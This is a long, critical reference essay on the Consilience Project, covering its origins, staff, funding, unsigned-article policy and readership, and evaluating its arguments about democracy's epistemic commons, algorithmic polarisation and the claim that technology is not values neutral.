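# The Consilience Project

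## The publication, its people, its rules and its readers

The Consilience Project is an online publication of long, unsigned essays about how societies work out what is true, how technology affects what people value, and why large efforts to solve problems often produce new ones. The Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, publishes it. A small team around the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger launched the site in 2021. In science and history, "consilience" means that independent lines of evidence converge on one conclusion, which can make the conclusion strong even when each line is weak on its own.

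The project's founding concern is sensemaking, the process by which people, alone or together, interpret information in order to decide what to do. Samo Burja, a political analyst on the startup team, described it in a 2021 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*, as fitting what one knows into a coherent model of what is going on. Much of this, in Burja's account, happens without words, through pattern recognition or a gut feeling of confusion. Burja argued that societies do it too, and that the different parts of a free society have to be able to correct each other. Burja distinguished sensemaking from meaning making (what people care about) and choice making (how they settle on one future over another), since someone can have a coherent picture of the world and still see no point in acting on it.

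The other central term is the metacrisis. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists technological change, geopolitical instability, ecological crisis and dependence on global supply chains, and uses "metacrisis" for these interconnected problems and the common dynamics that give rise to them. Schmachtenberger gave an example of such a dynamic on The Jim Rutt Show in April 2021. In his example, a government plants carbon-absorbing crops and feeds them with nitrogen fertiliser, which reduces carbon dioxide but enlarges the dead zones in the ocean, because the problem was defined by a single measure. The team suggests that the concept may serve as "a unified theory for making sense of the world". The definition does not support so large a claim, since many people would accept that crises feed each other and still doubt that they share a set of causes.

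### From beta site to occasional essays

Sloww's *The Consilience Project 101*, an admiring newsletter's guide for newcomers, dates the first slide deck to August 2020. The Consilience Project's *Executive Summary*, written before the launch, promised a beta site in the first quarter of 2021 with news, analysis of media coverage, and lessons in media literacy and civics. The team also planned to build a movement around the site, with innovation prizes, expert forums and a library of research tools. The site appeared roughly on time. Schmachtenberger described it in the April interview as a prototype about a week old, and Gurteen (2021), a blogger, reported the launch that June.

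By then the content had settled into three kinds. Foundation essays set out theory. The early essay "Democracy and the Epistemic Commons" argued that self-government depends on citizens who can understand the issues their government decides. Situational assessments covered current affairs, including China's infrastructure building in East Africa, the difference between French and American secularism, and Taiwan's use of digital tools in government. These were supposed to apply the theory, though Schmachtenberger conceded that the team had written the earliest ones before working out the theory.

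The third kind, MetaNews, was the most original. Its first case was a rumour from the George Floyd protests of 2020 that someone was planting pallets of bricks to provoke riots. People on the right blamed the left, people on the left blamed the right, others suspected the police, and much of the press denied that anyone was doing it. The team gathered every news article it could find about the rumour from those weeks, a couple of thousand, and used machine-learning tools to trace how hashtags spread and which apparently spontaneous trends someone had boosted. It left some of the questions open. Schmachtenberger said the team had chosen this case because it was easy, not because it mattered most. Such an analysis would be most useful on subjects like vaccines or climate change, but if an easy case takes this much work, those look close to unmanageable for a small staff.

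The Consilience Project's team now says that it no longer releases articles on a regular schedule and will publish related content at varying intervals. Alex Randall, one of the editors, explained the change in 2024 on Denizen, a podcast that counts the project among its partner organisations. Randall said the early articles drew enquiries to the institute, whose small staff then took on other work closer to its strategic aims. *The Consilience Project*, an entry in the directory of Second Renaissance, a sympathetic network, gives the project's active dates as 2021 to 2022. In its later period the project published two long feature essays, "Technology is Not Values Neutral" (2022), on how tools change what their users value, and "Development in Progress" (2024), a critique of the usual idea of progress.

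The Consilience Project has become mainly an archive. In August 2026 its front page still led with "Development in Progress" and displayed nothing newer. New writing has come out under the name of the Civilization Research Institute instead. The institute's *Reality Check* (2025), dated 30 January, argues that past attempts to improve the world offer no precedent for dealing with present catastrophic risks. The institute's site also carries a paper called "Prudent Problem Solving", and the Accidental Gods podcast directs listeners to it in its 1 December episode, *Reclaiming Progress* (2026).

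In 2021 Schmachtenberger said that the project would close after five years and hold a public post-mortem. He reasoned that an organisation that exists to solve a problem acquires an interest in never quite solving it. Burja said that after five years the method would either have failed or have made the project unnecessary. The five years ended in the spring of 2026. The project's current description of itself includes neither the deadline nor the post-mortem, and it refers to future publications. Dropping the deadline may have been sensible, but a post-mortem would have shown outsiders what the team thought it had achieved.

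### People and money

Schmachtenberger is the best known of the project's founders. *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a profile by Helena, which Sloww lists as founding partner, describes him as a founding member. The team page gives his role as project strategy. Zak Stein, who trained in education and psychology and co-founded the testing organisation Lectica, handles editorial work and strategy. Randall handles editorial work and policy. He holds a Cambridge doctorate in neuroscience and spent almost a decade as a policy adviser in the British government. According to Accidental Gods, he has since moved to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology.

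Two of the four listed contributors come from Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies political and social institutions. Burja, who founded the firm, contributed geopolitical analysis, and Ben Landau-Taylor, a senior researcher there, contributed work on economics. Burja told The Jim Rutt Show that one or two principal researchers laid out an article's argument, the team disputed it internally, and an editor then made the prose clear. The process took about a month. Few of the people involved had a background in journalism, which Burja considered an advantage.

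The institute owns the copyright, and the team states that the articles express the views of the institute as an organisation. Its legal name in tax records is Civilization Research Initiative. Grantable's *Civilization Research Initiative*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, gives these figures. The latest are from a Form 990-PF, the nonprofit return for private foundations.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets |
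|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,265,045 | $1,487,075 | $1,650,369 |
| 2023 | $4,094,131 | $3,142,538 | $2,692,074 |
| 2024 | $2,154,946 | $4,305,079 | $483,228 |

In 2024 the institute spent about twice what it took in, and its remaining assets would have covered about six weeks of spending at that rate. Schmachtenberger, as president, received $242,250. These figures are for the whole institute, so the publication's own costs cannot be worked out from them. Revenue nearly doubled in 2023, after the regular flow of articles had stopped, which fits Randall's account of competing work better than a lack of money as an explanation for the slowdown.

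### The rules, and the case for unsigned articles

The project does not charge readers, carry advertising or sell data. It refuses donations from anyone who wants to influence the content, and it treats even the suggestion of a conditional gift as a reason to investigate the donor. The team says it will do less if these limits leave it short of funds. Schmachtenberger defends the limits by arguing that advertising rewards whatever keeps people on a page, which outrage does better than nuance.

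These rules cover conditions attached to funding, but not dependence on a single funder. Granted's *Civilization Research Initiative*, another compilation of tax data, lists $4 million from one private grantmaker, the NoVo Foundation, across 2022 and 2023. That is close to two thirds of the institute's revenue for those years, if the two organisations' accounting periods line up. All of it was for general support, so it did not break the rules, but staff may still care about the opinion of a funder that large. Burja had named reliance on several donors as one of the standard protections against capture, and on these figures the institute did not have it.

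The most unusual rule is that articles have no bylines. The Consilience Project attributes every article collectively to "the House" and gives four reasons. Readers will respond to the content, not to whether they like or distrust its author. Writers can be truthful without fearing for their careers or fearing political retribution. Nobody has a personal reputation to build, so nobody has a motive to bend an article towards popularity. The whole team has reason to support every piece, whereas a lead author might favour his or her own. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host and an adviser to the project, says he proposed the policy because writers with bylines promote themselves and end up more flamboyant than their subject requires.

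The reasons about vanity and teamwork are plausible, though only insiders can tell whether the policy has had those effects. Protection for writers is a real benefit on subjects such as race or the origins of Covid. The claim about readers is less convincing, because a reader who knows little about Taiwanese government cannot check an article on it line by line. Such a reader relies on knowing what the author has studied, who employs the author and who might gain, and without that information has only the prose to judge by.

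Burja gave the best statement of this objection while explaining how the team vets its own sources. If a nonprofit publishes a paper on what a North Korean electromagnetic attack would do to the American power grid, he said, one should find out whether it only ever produces papers that point towards war before trusting it. The reasoning may still hold up, but a doubtful source calls for extra scrutiny. This is a good rule, but readers cannot apply it to the project's own authors because the articles have no bylines. Burja worked on the article on Taiwan and runs a firm that sells political analysis. There is no sign that the business affected the article, but readers learn of the connection from a podcast, and they have no reason to look for one when the article is unsigned.

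The project's reply is that the institute "assumes full responsibility for the content". This partly answers the objection, because critics can address a legal entity with named officers and public accounts, and the team page lists seventeen people with their fields. But taking responsibility for a claim does not show competence to make it, and according to the same page, an article need not represent every team member's view. Readers therefore know who belongs to the group, but not which members knew anything about an article's subject or agreed with what it said. *The Economist* also leaves its articles unsigned, but its readers can judge it by a very long record, whereas the project has published comparatively little.

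The policy has also weakened in practice. Randall has discussed "Development in Progress" on podcasts as one of its writers, and the host of Denizen told listeners that the paper reflects Schmachtenberger's current thinking. Podcast listeners therefore get the personalities the policy was meant to remove, while people who only read the site get no help in judging the writers' expertise. A short note under each article on the lead researchers' training and outside interests, without names, would answer most of the objection and barely weaken the four reasons for the policy.

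### Who reads it

Schmachtenberger said in 2021 that the audience would eventually have to be everybody. He first had in mind generally educated adults willing to spend half an hour on a demanding piece, especially those who already worried about catastrophic risk and found the usual remedies inadequate. The team planned to turn the essays into podcasts and animations for a wider public, and hoped that outsiders would carry the ideas to audiences it could not reach, such as young people on TikTok. The institute's own programme description, reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*, gives a narrower readership of individuals "in positions to help design viable future systems". According to the description, the institute also circulates private white papers and advises leaders in government, business and civic life.

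The size of the essays' audience is hard to establish. Randall says that the project got a very big audience very quickly, but gives no number. The visible attention comes mostly from sympathetic podcasts, newsletters and blogs, several of which have ties to the project. Rutt told listeners at the outset that he was an adviser and would be gentler than usual with his guest. Denizen is a partner. *Addressing the Sensemaking Crisis*, a page on Schmachtenberger's own website, Civilization Emerging, hosts an episode about the project by Dent, a community that wants to redesign the values and incentives of modern society. *The Consilience Project*, by the Lucis Trust, a spiritual organisation, describes the publication largely in the project's own terms. News searches for the project by name turn up similar material but no reporting by major newspapers.

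There is little evidence of academic use. A project site at Aalto University in Finland hosts a copy of *Reality Check*, which suggests that someone there found it useful. But *Reality Check* is the institute's paper, not one of the project's essays, and one hosted file doesn't show how often scholars or policymakers cite the paper or the essays.

The project's vocabulary has spread further than the publication itself. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using careful reasoning to do good, have debated the metacrisis. The blogger NonZeroSumJames, in *What Is the Meta-Crisis?*, credits Schmachtenberger as its key proponent but redefines it as a massive coordination problem rooted in how individuals behave collectively. This definition identifies a single cause, whereas the project's leaves the underlying dynamics open.

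The project may also have influence through people. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, sits on the institute's board. Civic Intelligence's *Tristan Harris*, a page drawn from tax returns, lists him as president of the Center for Humane Technology, Randall's new employer. Randall's account suggests that the early essays brought leaders to the institute for advice. If so, the essays have also influenced conversations that leave no public record.

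## Shared public knowledge and the problem facing open societies

The project's political essays start from the idea of a commons, a resource in which everyone has an equal interest, such as clean air. In its glossary, The Consilience Project applies the word to knowledge. The epistemic commons consists of the public and private spaces, such as town halls and Twitter, where people try to understand the issues facing their society, and the norms and institutions that support this learning. Anyone can use these spaces, and how each person uses them affects what everyone else can learn.

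The same glossary defines an open society as one with free exchange of information, public scrutiny of those in power and democratic government. A closed society restricts information and debate and imposes decisions from the top. The philosopher Karl Popper popularised the term "open society", and Royer notes in *Open Society Unresolved* that its meaning has been contested ever since. Royer regards answers to moral and political questions in such a society as always provisional. The project's early essays emphasise agreement more than Royer does and treat the loss of consensus as a symptom of decline.

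### Why self-government needs a commons

The Consilience Project's February 2021 paper "Democracy and the Epistemic Commons" argues in five steps that the United States is losing the conditions for self-government.

1. Citizens of a democracy are ultimately responsible for how it is governed. They have to identify the important problems, choose workable policies and vote out leaders who fail.
2. Good decisions depend on good sensemaking. A monarchy or one-party state needs this mainly in its rulers, but a democracy needs it across the whole public.
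3. Nobody can process all the relevant information alone. People therefore rely on shared norms and trusted institutions, such as the press and the universities, to sort true claims from false ones.
4. These institutions have failed. National news companies have become more partisan and have grown as local papers collapsed, universities have split into a few elite winners and many losers, and social media platforms choose what people see by methods that nobody outside can inspect.
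5. Democracy therefore stops working. Voters pick the wrong leaders and policies, their consent means little because they do not know what they are consenting to, and powerful people use their power to acquire more.

The claim about the whole public is stronger than the argument requires. Voters can follow a party, a union or a newspaper whose record they know, and they can punish a government for rising prices without understanding monetary policy. American voters removed the party that held the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that democracy "has essentially failed". Some libertarian writers also worry about ignorant voters but conclude that markets or knowledgeable elites would decide better. To resist that conclusion, the project has to show that ordinary citizens can become well enough informed, and the essay supports this largely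 with quotations from the American founders.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. The team mentions economic instability and rising inequality as possible reasons the institutions failed. In another essay, The Consilience Project argues that corporations and activist groups reward intellectuals for defending positions chosen in advance, so arguments without a backer often go unheard. In that case, concentrated power comes first and then damages the commons. Both processes can happen at once, but they call for different remedies. If money determines which arguments people hear, limits on campaign finance or media ownership may achieve more than teaching citizens to reason well.

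To say that the commons has failed implies that it once worked. The team's model is the coffee houses, salons and letter-writing networks of the 17th and 18th centuries. Those networks were small, and the American republic that grew out of them denied the vote to women, enslaved people and many poor men. Broadcasting later reached almost everyone, but it was a hierarchy in which institutions created content, gatekeepers approved it and audiences consumed it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A speaker in Harvard Law School's *The algorithm has primacy over media* recalled it as a monopoly of three white men who decided what was news each evening. The team itself refers to the media's and the schools' "former monopoly on consensus reality". A monopoly can produce agreement, but it is an odd model for a society based on free exchange.

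High trust is also weak evidence that people believe true things. In 1964, about three quarters of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government most of the time. That same year, officials gave Congress a misleading account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and Congress authorised force in Vietnam. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that older institutions did certain jobs, such as reporting on local councils, that nobody now does in many towns.

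The essay's historical cases only weakly support the idea that the right culture has to come before democratic institutions. The team cites Weimar Germany, the Second Spanish Republic, Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq as places where these institutions arrived without that culture and failed or stalled. But West Germany and Japan both became lasting democracies after 1945, supervised by occupying armies, even though the essay counts Germany as lacking the necessary culture only a generation earlier.

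### Between fragmentation and control

The Consilience Project's *Open Societies Must Evolve With the Information Revolution*, also from 2021, compares Western platforms with China's internet. Western platforms reward outrage because they depend on advertising. Users sort themselves into like-minded groups, and fringe groups gain members and then split into smaller, more zealous ones, until little common ground is left. The Chinese state has built a separate internet behind its "Great Firewall", with its own equivalents of Twitter, Amazon and Uber, and uses it for censorship and propaganda. On this account, a technology that many Westerners expected to open China has strengthened the Chinese state and weakened open societies.

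Letting the big platforms police what people say to solve this problem would lead to what the team calls information feudalism, in which elections and constitutional rights survive on paper but a few companies decide who gets heard. The essay attributes the small number of companies to Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. A network with ten times as many users would then be worth a hundred times as much, and newcomers could hardly catch up.

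This overstates the advantage, because most users of a large network never deal with most of the others. The Consilience Project's own "Development in Progress" describes how TikTok drew users away from Instagram and YouTube with short videos. The companies have not steadily tightened their control of speech either. Elon Musk loosened Twitter's rules after buying it in 2022, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Still, one owner or chief executive could make each of these changes almost alone, which is the concentration of power the essay warns about.

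Schmachtenberger describes the same dilemma more generally. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends. The Consilience Project's *Rebel Wisdom*, a page introducing a 2022 conversation, describes two likely attractors for a civilisation with ever more powerful technology: chaotic breakdown, and the authoritarian control that people build to prevent it. "The third attractor" is Schmachtenberger's name for a future that avoids both. In P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the writer Benjamin Life explains that the two dangers are hard to treat separately because people build controls to escape chaos, then risk chaos again when they escape the controls.

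The concept is useful for testing proposals. For example, a policy that reduces disinformation by giving one company a veto over speech would fail the test. But the concept specifies what to avoid and gives little detail about the future it describes, and the 2021 essay concedes that fitting the internet into an open society "remains an unsolved problem". The concept may also understate the number of options, since most democracies have spent years in a muddled state between breakdown and tyranny.

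The dilemma is sharpest if closed states handle the internet well. The 2021 essay states that China had so far experienced no internet-enabled upheaval. On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, in western China, killed ten people, and many Chinese suspected that Covid restrictions had trapped the victims. Videos of the fire spread online faster than censors could remove them. Within days, crowds were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign. In early December, the government dropped most of its Covid controls. It was also under pressure from a fast-spreading variant and a weak economy, so it is unclear how much the protests influenced the decision. The police later detained participants, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

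The protests refute the essay's larger suggestion that China had absorbed the internet "seamlessly", though they do not strictly refute the claim itself, which the team had dated to 2021. It seems more accurate to say that a closed state can contain online unrest, but that doing so takes constant effort and has drawbacks. Another of the project's essays already supports this view. It describes how, from November 2020, the Chinese government halted the flotation of the financial company Ant Group, opened an antitrust investigation into its parent company, Alibaba, and restricted data collection, because it saw large technology companies as rivals for the power to govern. Censorship also keeps information from the censors' own superiors. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus, at a time when China's leaders badly needed such warnings.

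### How the commons decays without lies

People can damage shared knowledge while saying only true things. In "How to Mislead with Facts", The Consilience Project identifies three ways to do it: removing a fact from its context, selecting some facts and leaving out others, and presenting a fact in an emotional frame that dictates its meaning. In one example, an audience hears that a great many studies agree but never hears about the studies of rival explanations, so an open question looks like a consensus. The team argues that fact-checking can make this worse, since an officially verified fact is more persuasive in a misleading argument.

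The essay's remedy is to ask four questions about a fact: whether it is true, what its context and limits are, what other facts belong beside it, and how people with different values would frame it. These questions can be applied to the project's own comparison of China and the United States. The team reports that Chinese output per person rose from about $950 in 2000 to over $10,000 in 2019, while American output per person did not even double. The figures are correct, but poor countries can grow fast by adopting technology that rich countries already have. The comparison also leaves out the American amounts, which rose from about $36,000 to about $65,000. Output per person therefore rose by roughly $29,000 in the United States and $9,000 in China, and the gap between them widened. The team frames its figures as a sign of China's success and American sluggishness, but a writer with the opposite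 thesis could use the same data to show America pulling further ahead.

The Consilience Project's 2022 essay *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* defines bad faith communication as an attempt to get people to agree or behave in a certain way, whether or not it improves mutual understanding. The essay describes a spiral that begins when members of one camp conclude that the other cannot be trusted. They then regard honest engagement as naive, or even as wrong because it lends respectability to dangerous people, and they turn to ridicule, selective facts and pressure on their own members to conform. The other camp takes this as proof of its own suspicions and does the same, until even a call for honest discussion looks like a trick. The team expects the spiral to end in violence or in a government that coordinates people by force.

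The account of the spiral is convincing because it works even if nobody is wicked and each side does what seems right given what it believes about the other. The essay also has a more realistic aim than the writing of 2021. Its aim is to keep communication possible between people who disagree, and it describes seeking agreement in most such cases as naive. But the team admits that people can fake every sign of good faith and deny every sign of bad faith. The claim that bad faith is steadily increasing is therefore very hard to check, and the essay includes no measurement of it. The comparison of the present with eras of failed states and total war has even less support.

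### Do ranking algorithms polarise people?

The Consilience Project's glossary treats polarisation as a by-product of algorithms that maximise engagement. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which a user clicks on posts that match his or her politics, the ranking system treats the clicks as a sign of interest, and the user sees more posts like them. The project's *Social Media Enables Undue Influence* goes further and claims that social media has crossed from persuasion into coercion.

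There is good evidence that such systems promote hostile material. Milli and colleagues found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking amplified posts hostile to the other party, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed on Bluesky amplified toxic posts and led users to perceive more polarisation.

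It is harder to show that these feeds make people dislike their opponents more. Researchers call this dislike affective polarisation and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The largest tests took place around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, studied 23,000 users and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third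 for some of them, which also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or hostility to democracy. Showing people fewer of these posts raised their ratings of the other party by about 2.1 degrees on the thermometer, and showing them more lowered the ratings by a similar amount. Chronological order does not single out such posts, which may explain why the Meta experiments found no effect.

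In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes of this kind last. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. Across the five rankings together, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The wider index of polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the effect can accurately be described either as tiny or as undoing two and a half years of growth.

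The sample was not representative of the country, since about 62% of participants leaned Democratic. The last survey received only 3,739 responses, and the extension could not change feeds on phones. However, Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post for attention would adapt to the new ranking.

Simulations raise the possibility that much of the trouble would persist without ranking algorithms. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a minimal platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow one another. Even without an engagement-maximising algorithm, the agents formed partisan clusters, a few accounts gained most of the attention, and posts from extreme accounts spread furthest. Real people also prefer to connect with others like themselves. However, the language model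 was trained on human text, including some from existing platforms, so the agents may simply have reproduced habits that those platforms encouraged.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the project's. Feeds select hostile posts, which make people slightly more hostile, but feeds are unlikely to be the main cause of a trend that began well before they existed. The project's claim of coercion has even less support, since six months of altered feeds should have changed people much more if the platforms controlled their minds. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence that most users rarely see misleading or untrustworthy content. Such studies may undercount it, though, because true facts used misleadingly are hard to detect.

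### Better feeds, better citizens

The Consilience Project asks what would happen if Facebook's algorithms were designed to teach users instead of keeping them on the screen, and if Google put its resources into open-source tools for self-government like those in Taiwan. In "Development in Progress", it predicts that redesigned platforms could improve mental health, understanding, civic participation and family life while reducing polarisation, disinformation and violence.

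Bridging-based ranking is the redesign that comes closest to these hopes. Nieman Lab describes it as an algorithm meant to build trust and understanding between people with different perspectives. X's Community Notes work in a related way. Users write corrections to posts, and the system displays a correction when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. According to a talk in SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of transcripts, the idea drew on Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used to find unexpected agreement. No company official has to rule on what is true, so this is a modest working example of what a third attractor would require. But people most need a common view on divisive claims, and a note on such a claim stays hidden if the two sides cannot agree on it.

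One of the five rankings in the 2024 experiment replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. On its own, it did not reduce polarisation by a statistically significant amount. Only two of the rankings did, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added news from credible sources. Across all five, Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. These results fall far short of the cascade of benefits that the project predicts. The project's team could fairly reply that it also wants to change the advertising business, which reordering posts leaves intact.

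Other designs involve trade-offs. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan content declined, but the feeds may have reinforced echo chambers. Healthier feeds do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the six-month experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. In the earlier ten-day test on X, people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time there, according to ScienceBlog. The project argues that companies will not reform themselves because their profits depend on engagement. These results suggest that healthier feeds do conflict with engagement, but less than the team assumes, at least on some platforms.

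The project places its greatest hopes in citizens. It wants a revival of civic virtue, the habit of acting for the good of one's community, and a cultural enlightenment, in which a culture examines itself and reimagines its institutions. Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that the new institutions should grow from the bottom up, because modern technology could otherwise let a small group impose them on everyone else. This fits the project's opposition to central control, but the reasoning is circular. Better institutions are supposed to come from a more reflective culture, but such a culture, according to the essays, depends on good schools and an honest press.

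The project also asks a lot of individuals. The team writes that even to begin, a whole national or global population must be capable of good sensemaking, dialogue and civic virtue, and it admits that discovering the right virtues will be the hardest part. Few citizens could check what they read as thoroughly as the project's staff checked the rumour about bricks, so most will go on depending on people and institutions they trust. The project could have tested its approach on a small scale by measuring whether its readers got better at spotting misleading arguments, but there is no sign that it did.

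## The argument that technology is never neutral about values

The essays on public knowledge treat social media mainly as a fault in how democracies inform themselves. *Technology is Not Values Neutral: Ending the Reign of Nihilistic Design*, which the project published in June 2022, argues much more broadly that every technology, from the plow to the smartphone, changes what people care about, and that designers should treat those changes as part of their job.

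The team bases the argument on an analogy with pollution. An externality, such as factory smoke, is a harm or benefit to other people that those causing it do not take into account. A psychosocial externality is an effect of this kind on minds, relationships, culture or values. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 067*, Zak Stein asks why nobody shuts down TikTok the way regulators would shut down a factory that dumped waste into the water supply. He answers that people do not yet think of damage to minds as pollution.

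### The orthodoxy and four ways to design

The Consilience Project criticizes what it calls, following the political theorist Langdon Winner, the "technological orthodoxy". This orthodoxy holds that people fully understand the technologies they create and have them firmly under control. It also holds that technologies are neutral, so any benefit or harm depends on how people use them, and that progress means building ever larger, more complex and more energy-hungry systems.

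Winner set out the first three claims in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and doubted all of them. He argued that specialists understand little beyond their own segment, and that weapons systems and road networks seem to grow by their own momentum. He also argued that technologies favour some ends over others, and asked who would call industrial machinery neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

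Each tenet can be true or false independently of the others. Someone who knows nothing about engines, and who thinks no planner controls the growth of traffic, can still believe that cars are only as good or bad as their drivers. Most of the team's evidence concerns effects that nobody foresaw. This is evidence against the tenets that people understand and control technology, but rejecting the tenet that technology is neutral requires a separate argument.

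The team sorts designers by what they assume about values. "Axiological" comes from axiology, the philosophical study of value.

| Approach | Assumption | Place in the team's history |
|---|---|---|
| Naively optimistic | Technology brings good values with it | Early modern period |
| Luddite | Technology brings bad values with it, so people should roll it back | Reaction against the machine age |
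| Nihilistic | Designers can ignore or play down values, because a tool has only the values its users give it | Dominant today |
| Axiological | Technology carries values and creates new ones, so effects on minds and society are goals and limits of design | The team's proposal |

The team admits that these categories are not based on sociological evidence. It also dismisses the luddite approach too quickly. It argues that groups that refuse new technology lose power to groups that adopt it. That makes refusal a losing strategy, but it does not show that the luddites were wrong about the harm.

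"Nihilistic" is an odd word for companies that plainly have goals. Stein told The Jim Rutt Show that the team chose it to provoke designers who believe they have strong values. He said Facebook's founders probably did want to connect people, but revenue later became more important, and that companies default to money when they haven't thought about any other value. Rutt replied that Facebook at first pursued growth and time spent on the site more than profit. On either account, the complaint is that the company's values were shallow, but the team gives no standard for telling deep values from shallow ones.

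### Five propositions

The team offers five propositions as a starting point for axiological design, and describes them as a summary of earlier work in design ethics.

1. People create technology in pursuit of values, and the technology then changes values. What comes out may differ from what went in. Social networks were meant to bring people closer, yet heavy users report feeling more isolated.
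2. Technologies need other technologies. The car needed refineries, roads and filling stations. Rutt recalled that early motorists crossed America with cans of petrol on the roof, until filling stations spread in the 1920s. Such a set eventually becomes infrastructure that everyone takes for granted.
3. Technology becomes a habitat. Humans adapt to their surroundings, and most now live in surroundings that other humans built, so they form habits around whatever is there.
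4. Technology shifts power in unpredictable ways. Early adopters gain an advantage, and others have to follow or fall behind. People could once take or leave a smartphone, but as more of social life moved onto it, going without became a serious handicap.
5. Technology shapes attention and ideas. To someone with a chainsaw and a mill, a forest starts to look like lumber. Freud described the mind in terms of a steam engine, and psychologists now often use the computer.

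The fourth proposition is the strongest objection to the idea that everything is up to the user, because that idea assumes the user can decline. Once most customers have voluntarily bought smartphones, a bank can close branches and a restaurant can stop printing menus. People who never wanted a phone then lose those options too, though nobody voted for that result.

The first proposition has weaker support than the team suggests. A link between heavy social media use and isolation does not establish which came first, because lonely people may turn to social media. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) provide better evidence in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so they could compare students who had just gained access with students who had not. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health.

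### The smartphone, the scale and the plow

The smartphone is the team's main example. Its designers valued communication and access to information, but the team says it also changed how people value meeting in person, memorising things and learning from books. The team suggests that the phone and related technologies have changed human behaviour and psychology more in two decades than perhaps any earlier technology, religion or empire did in the same time. This is conjecture, and the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is a possible counterexample. Between 1519 and 1539 the Spanish destroyed the Aztec state, imposed a new religion and brought diseases that killed a large part of the population.

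The team makes a more specific claim about GPS, that phone navigation gets people where they want to go but weakens their sense of direction. The interview supports this with an anecdote about a woman who ended up some 30 miles off course when her GPS failed. Stein had heard so many similar stories that he compared them to an urban legend, and he took this as a sign that they were broadly true. That is a poor inference, but the claim has some backing. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in between. The sample is tiny and nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, so the finding is suggestive at best.

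Even if GPS does weaken people's sense of direction, it has not obviously changed anyone's values. The team asks what value a good sense of direction has now. But a skill can become less useful without people admiring it less, and neither change makes them care less about honesty or kindness. The team uses "value" to mean usefulness, esteem or moral principle, and evidence about usefulness is much easier to find than evidence about moral principle.

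The bathroom scale did change what people care about. It gave almost anyone an accurate, private measurement of their own weight. In the team's account, people then came to treat that number as a measure of health far beyond its medical worth, and industries grew up around lowering it. Stein sees the same pattern in standardised tests and gross domestic product, where a number that is easy to obtain crowds out what it was supposed to represent. This seems right, and it is probably the essay's most useful idea for a working designer, but the details are shakier. The team names body mass index as a better indicator than weight, but doctors calculate the index from weight and height, so they still need the scale. People were also concerned about their weight before bathroom scales were common. Crawford and colleagues, in *Our metrics ourselves*, trace the promise of self-knowledge through weighing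 back more than a century, and Americans were paying a penny to weigh themselves in drugstores and railway stations well before most owned a scale.

The team also reports "a clear correlation" between the availability of bathroom scales and increases in anorexia. Scales spread during the same decades as fashion magazines, slimming products and psychiatric diagnosis, any of which could produce the correlation, and people who already worry about their weight are more likely to buy a scale. Stein conceded in the interview that the link is not causal, because some societies have bathroom scales and much less anorexia than the United States. But he also made a causal claim, that the change in how anorexics see themselves would not have happened without the scale's popularity. He may mean that the scale is necessary but not sufficient. This cannot be true of the illness as a whole, because the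 English physician William Gull named anorexia nervosa in the 1870s, before scales were common in homes. The correlation also does not establish that a scale makes the illness worse for someone who has it, though it may well do so.

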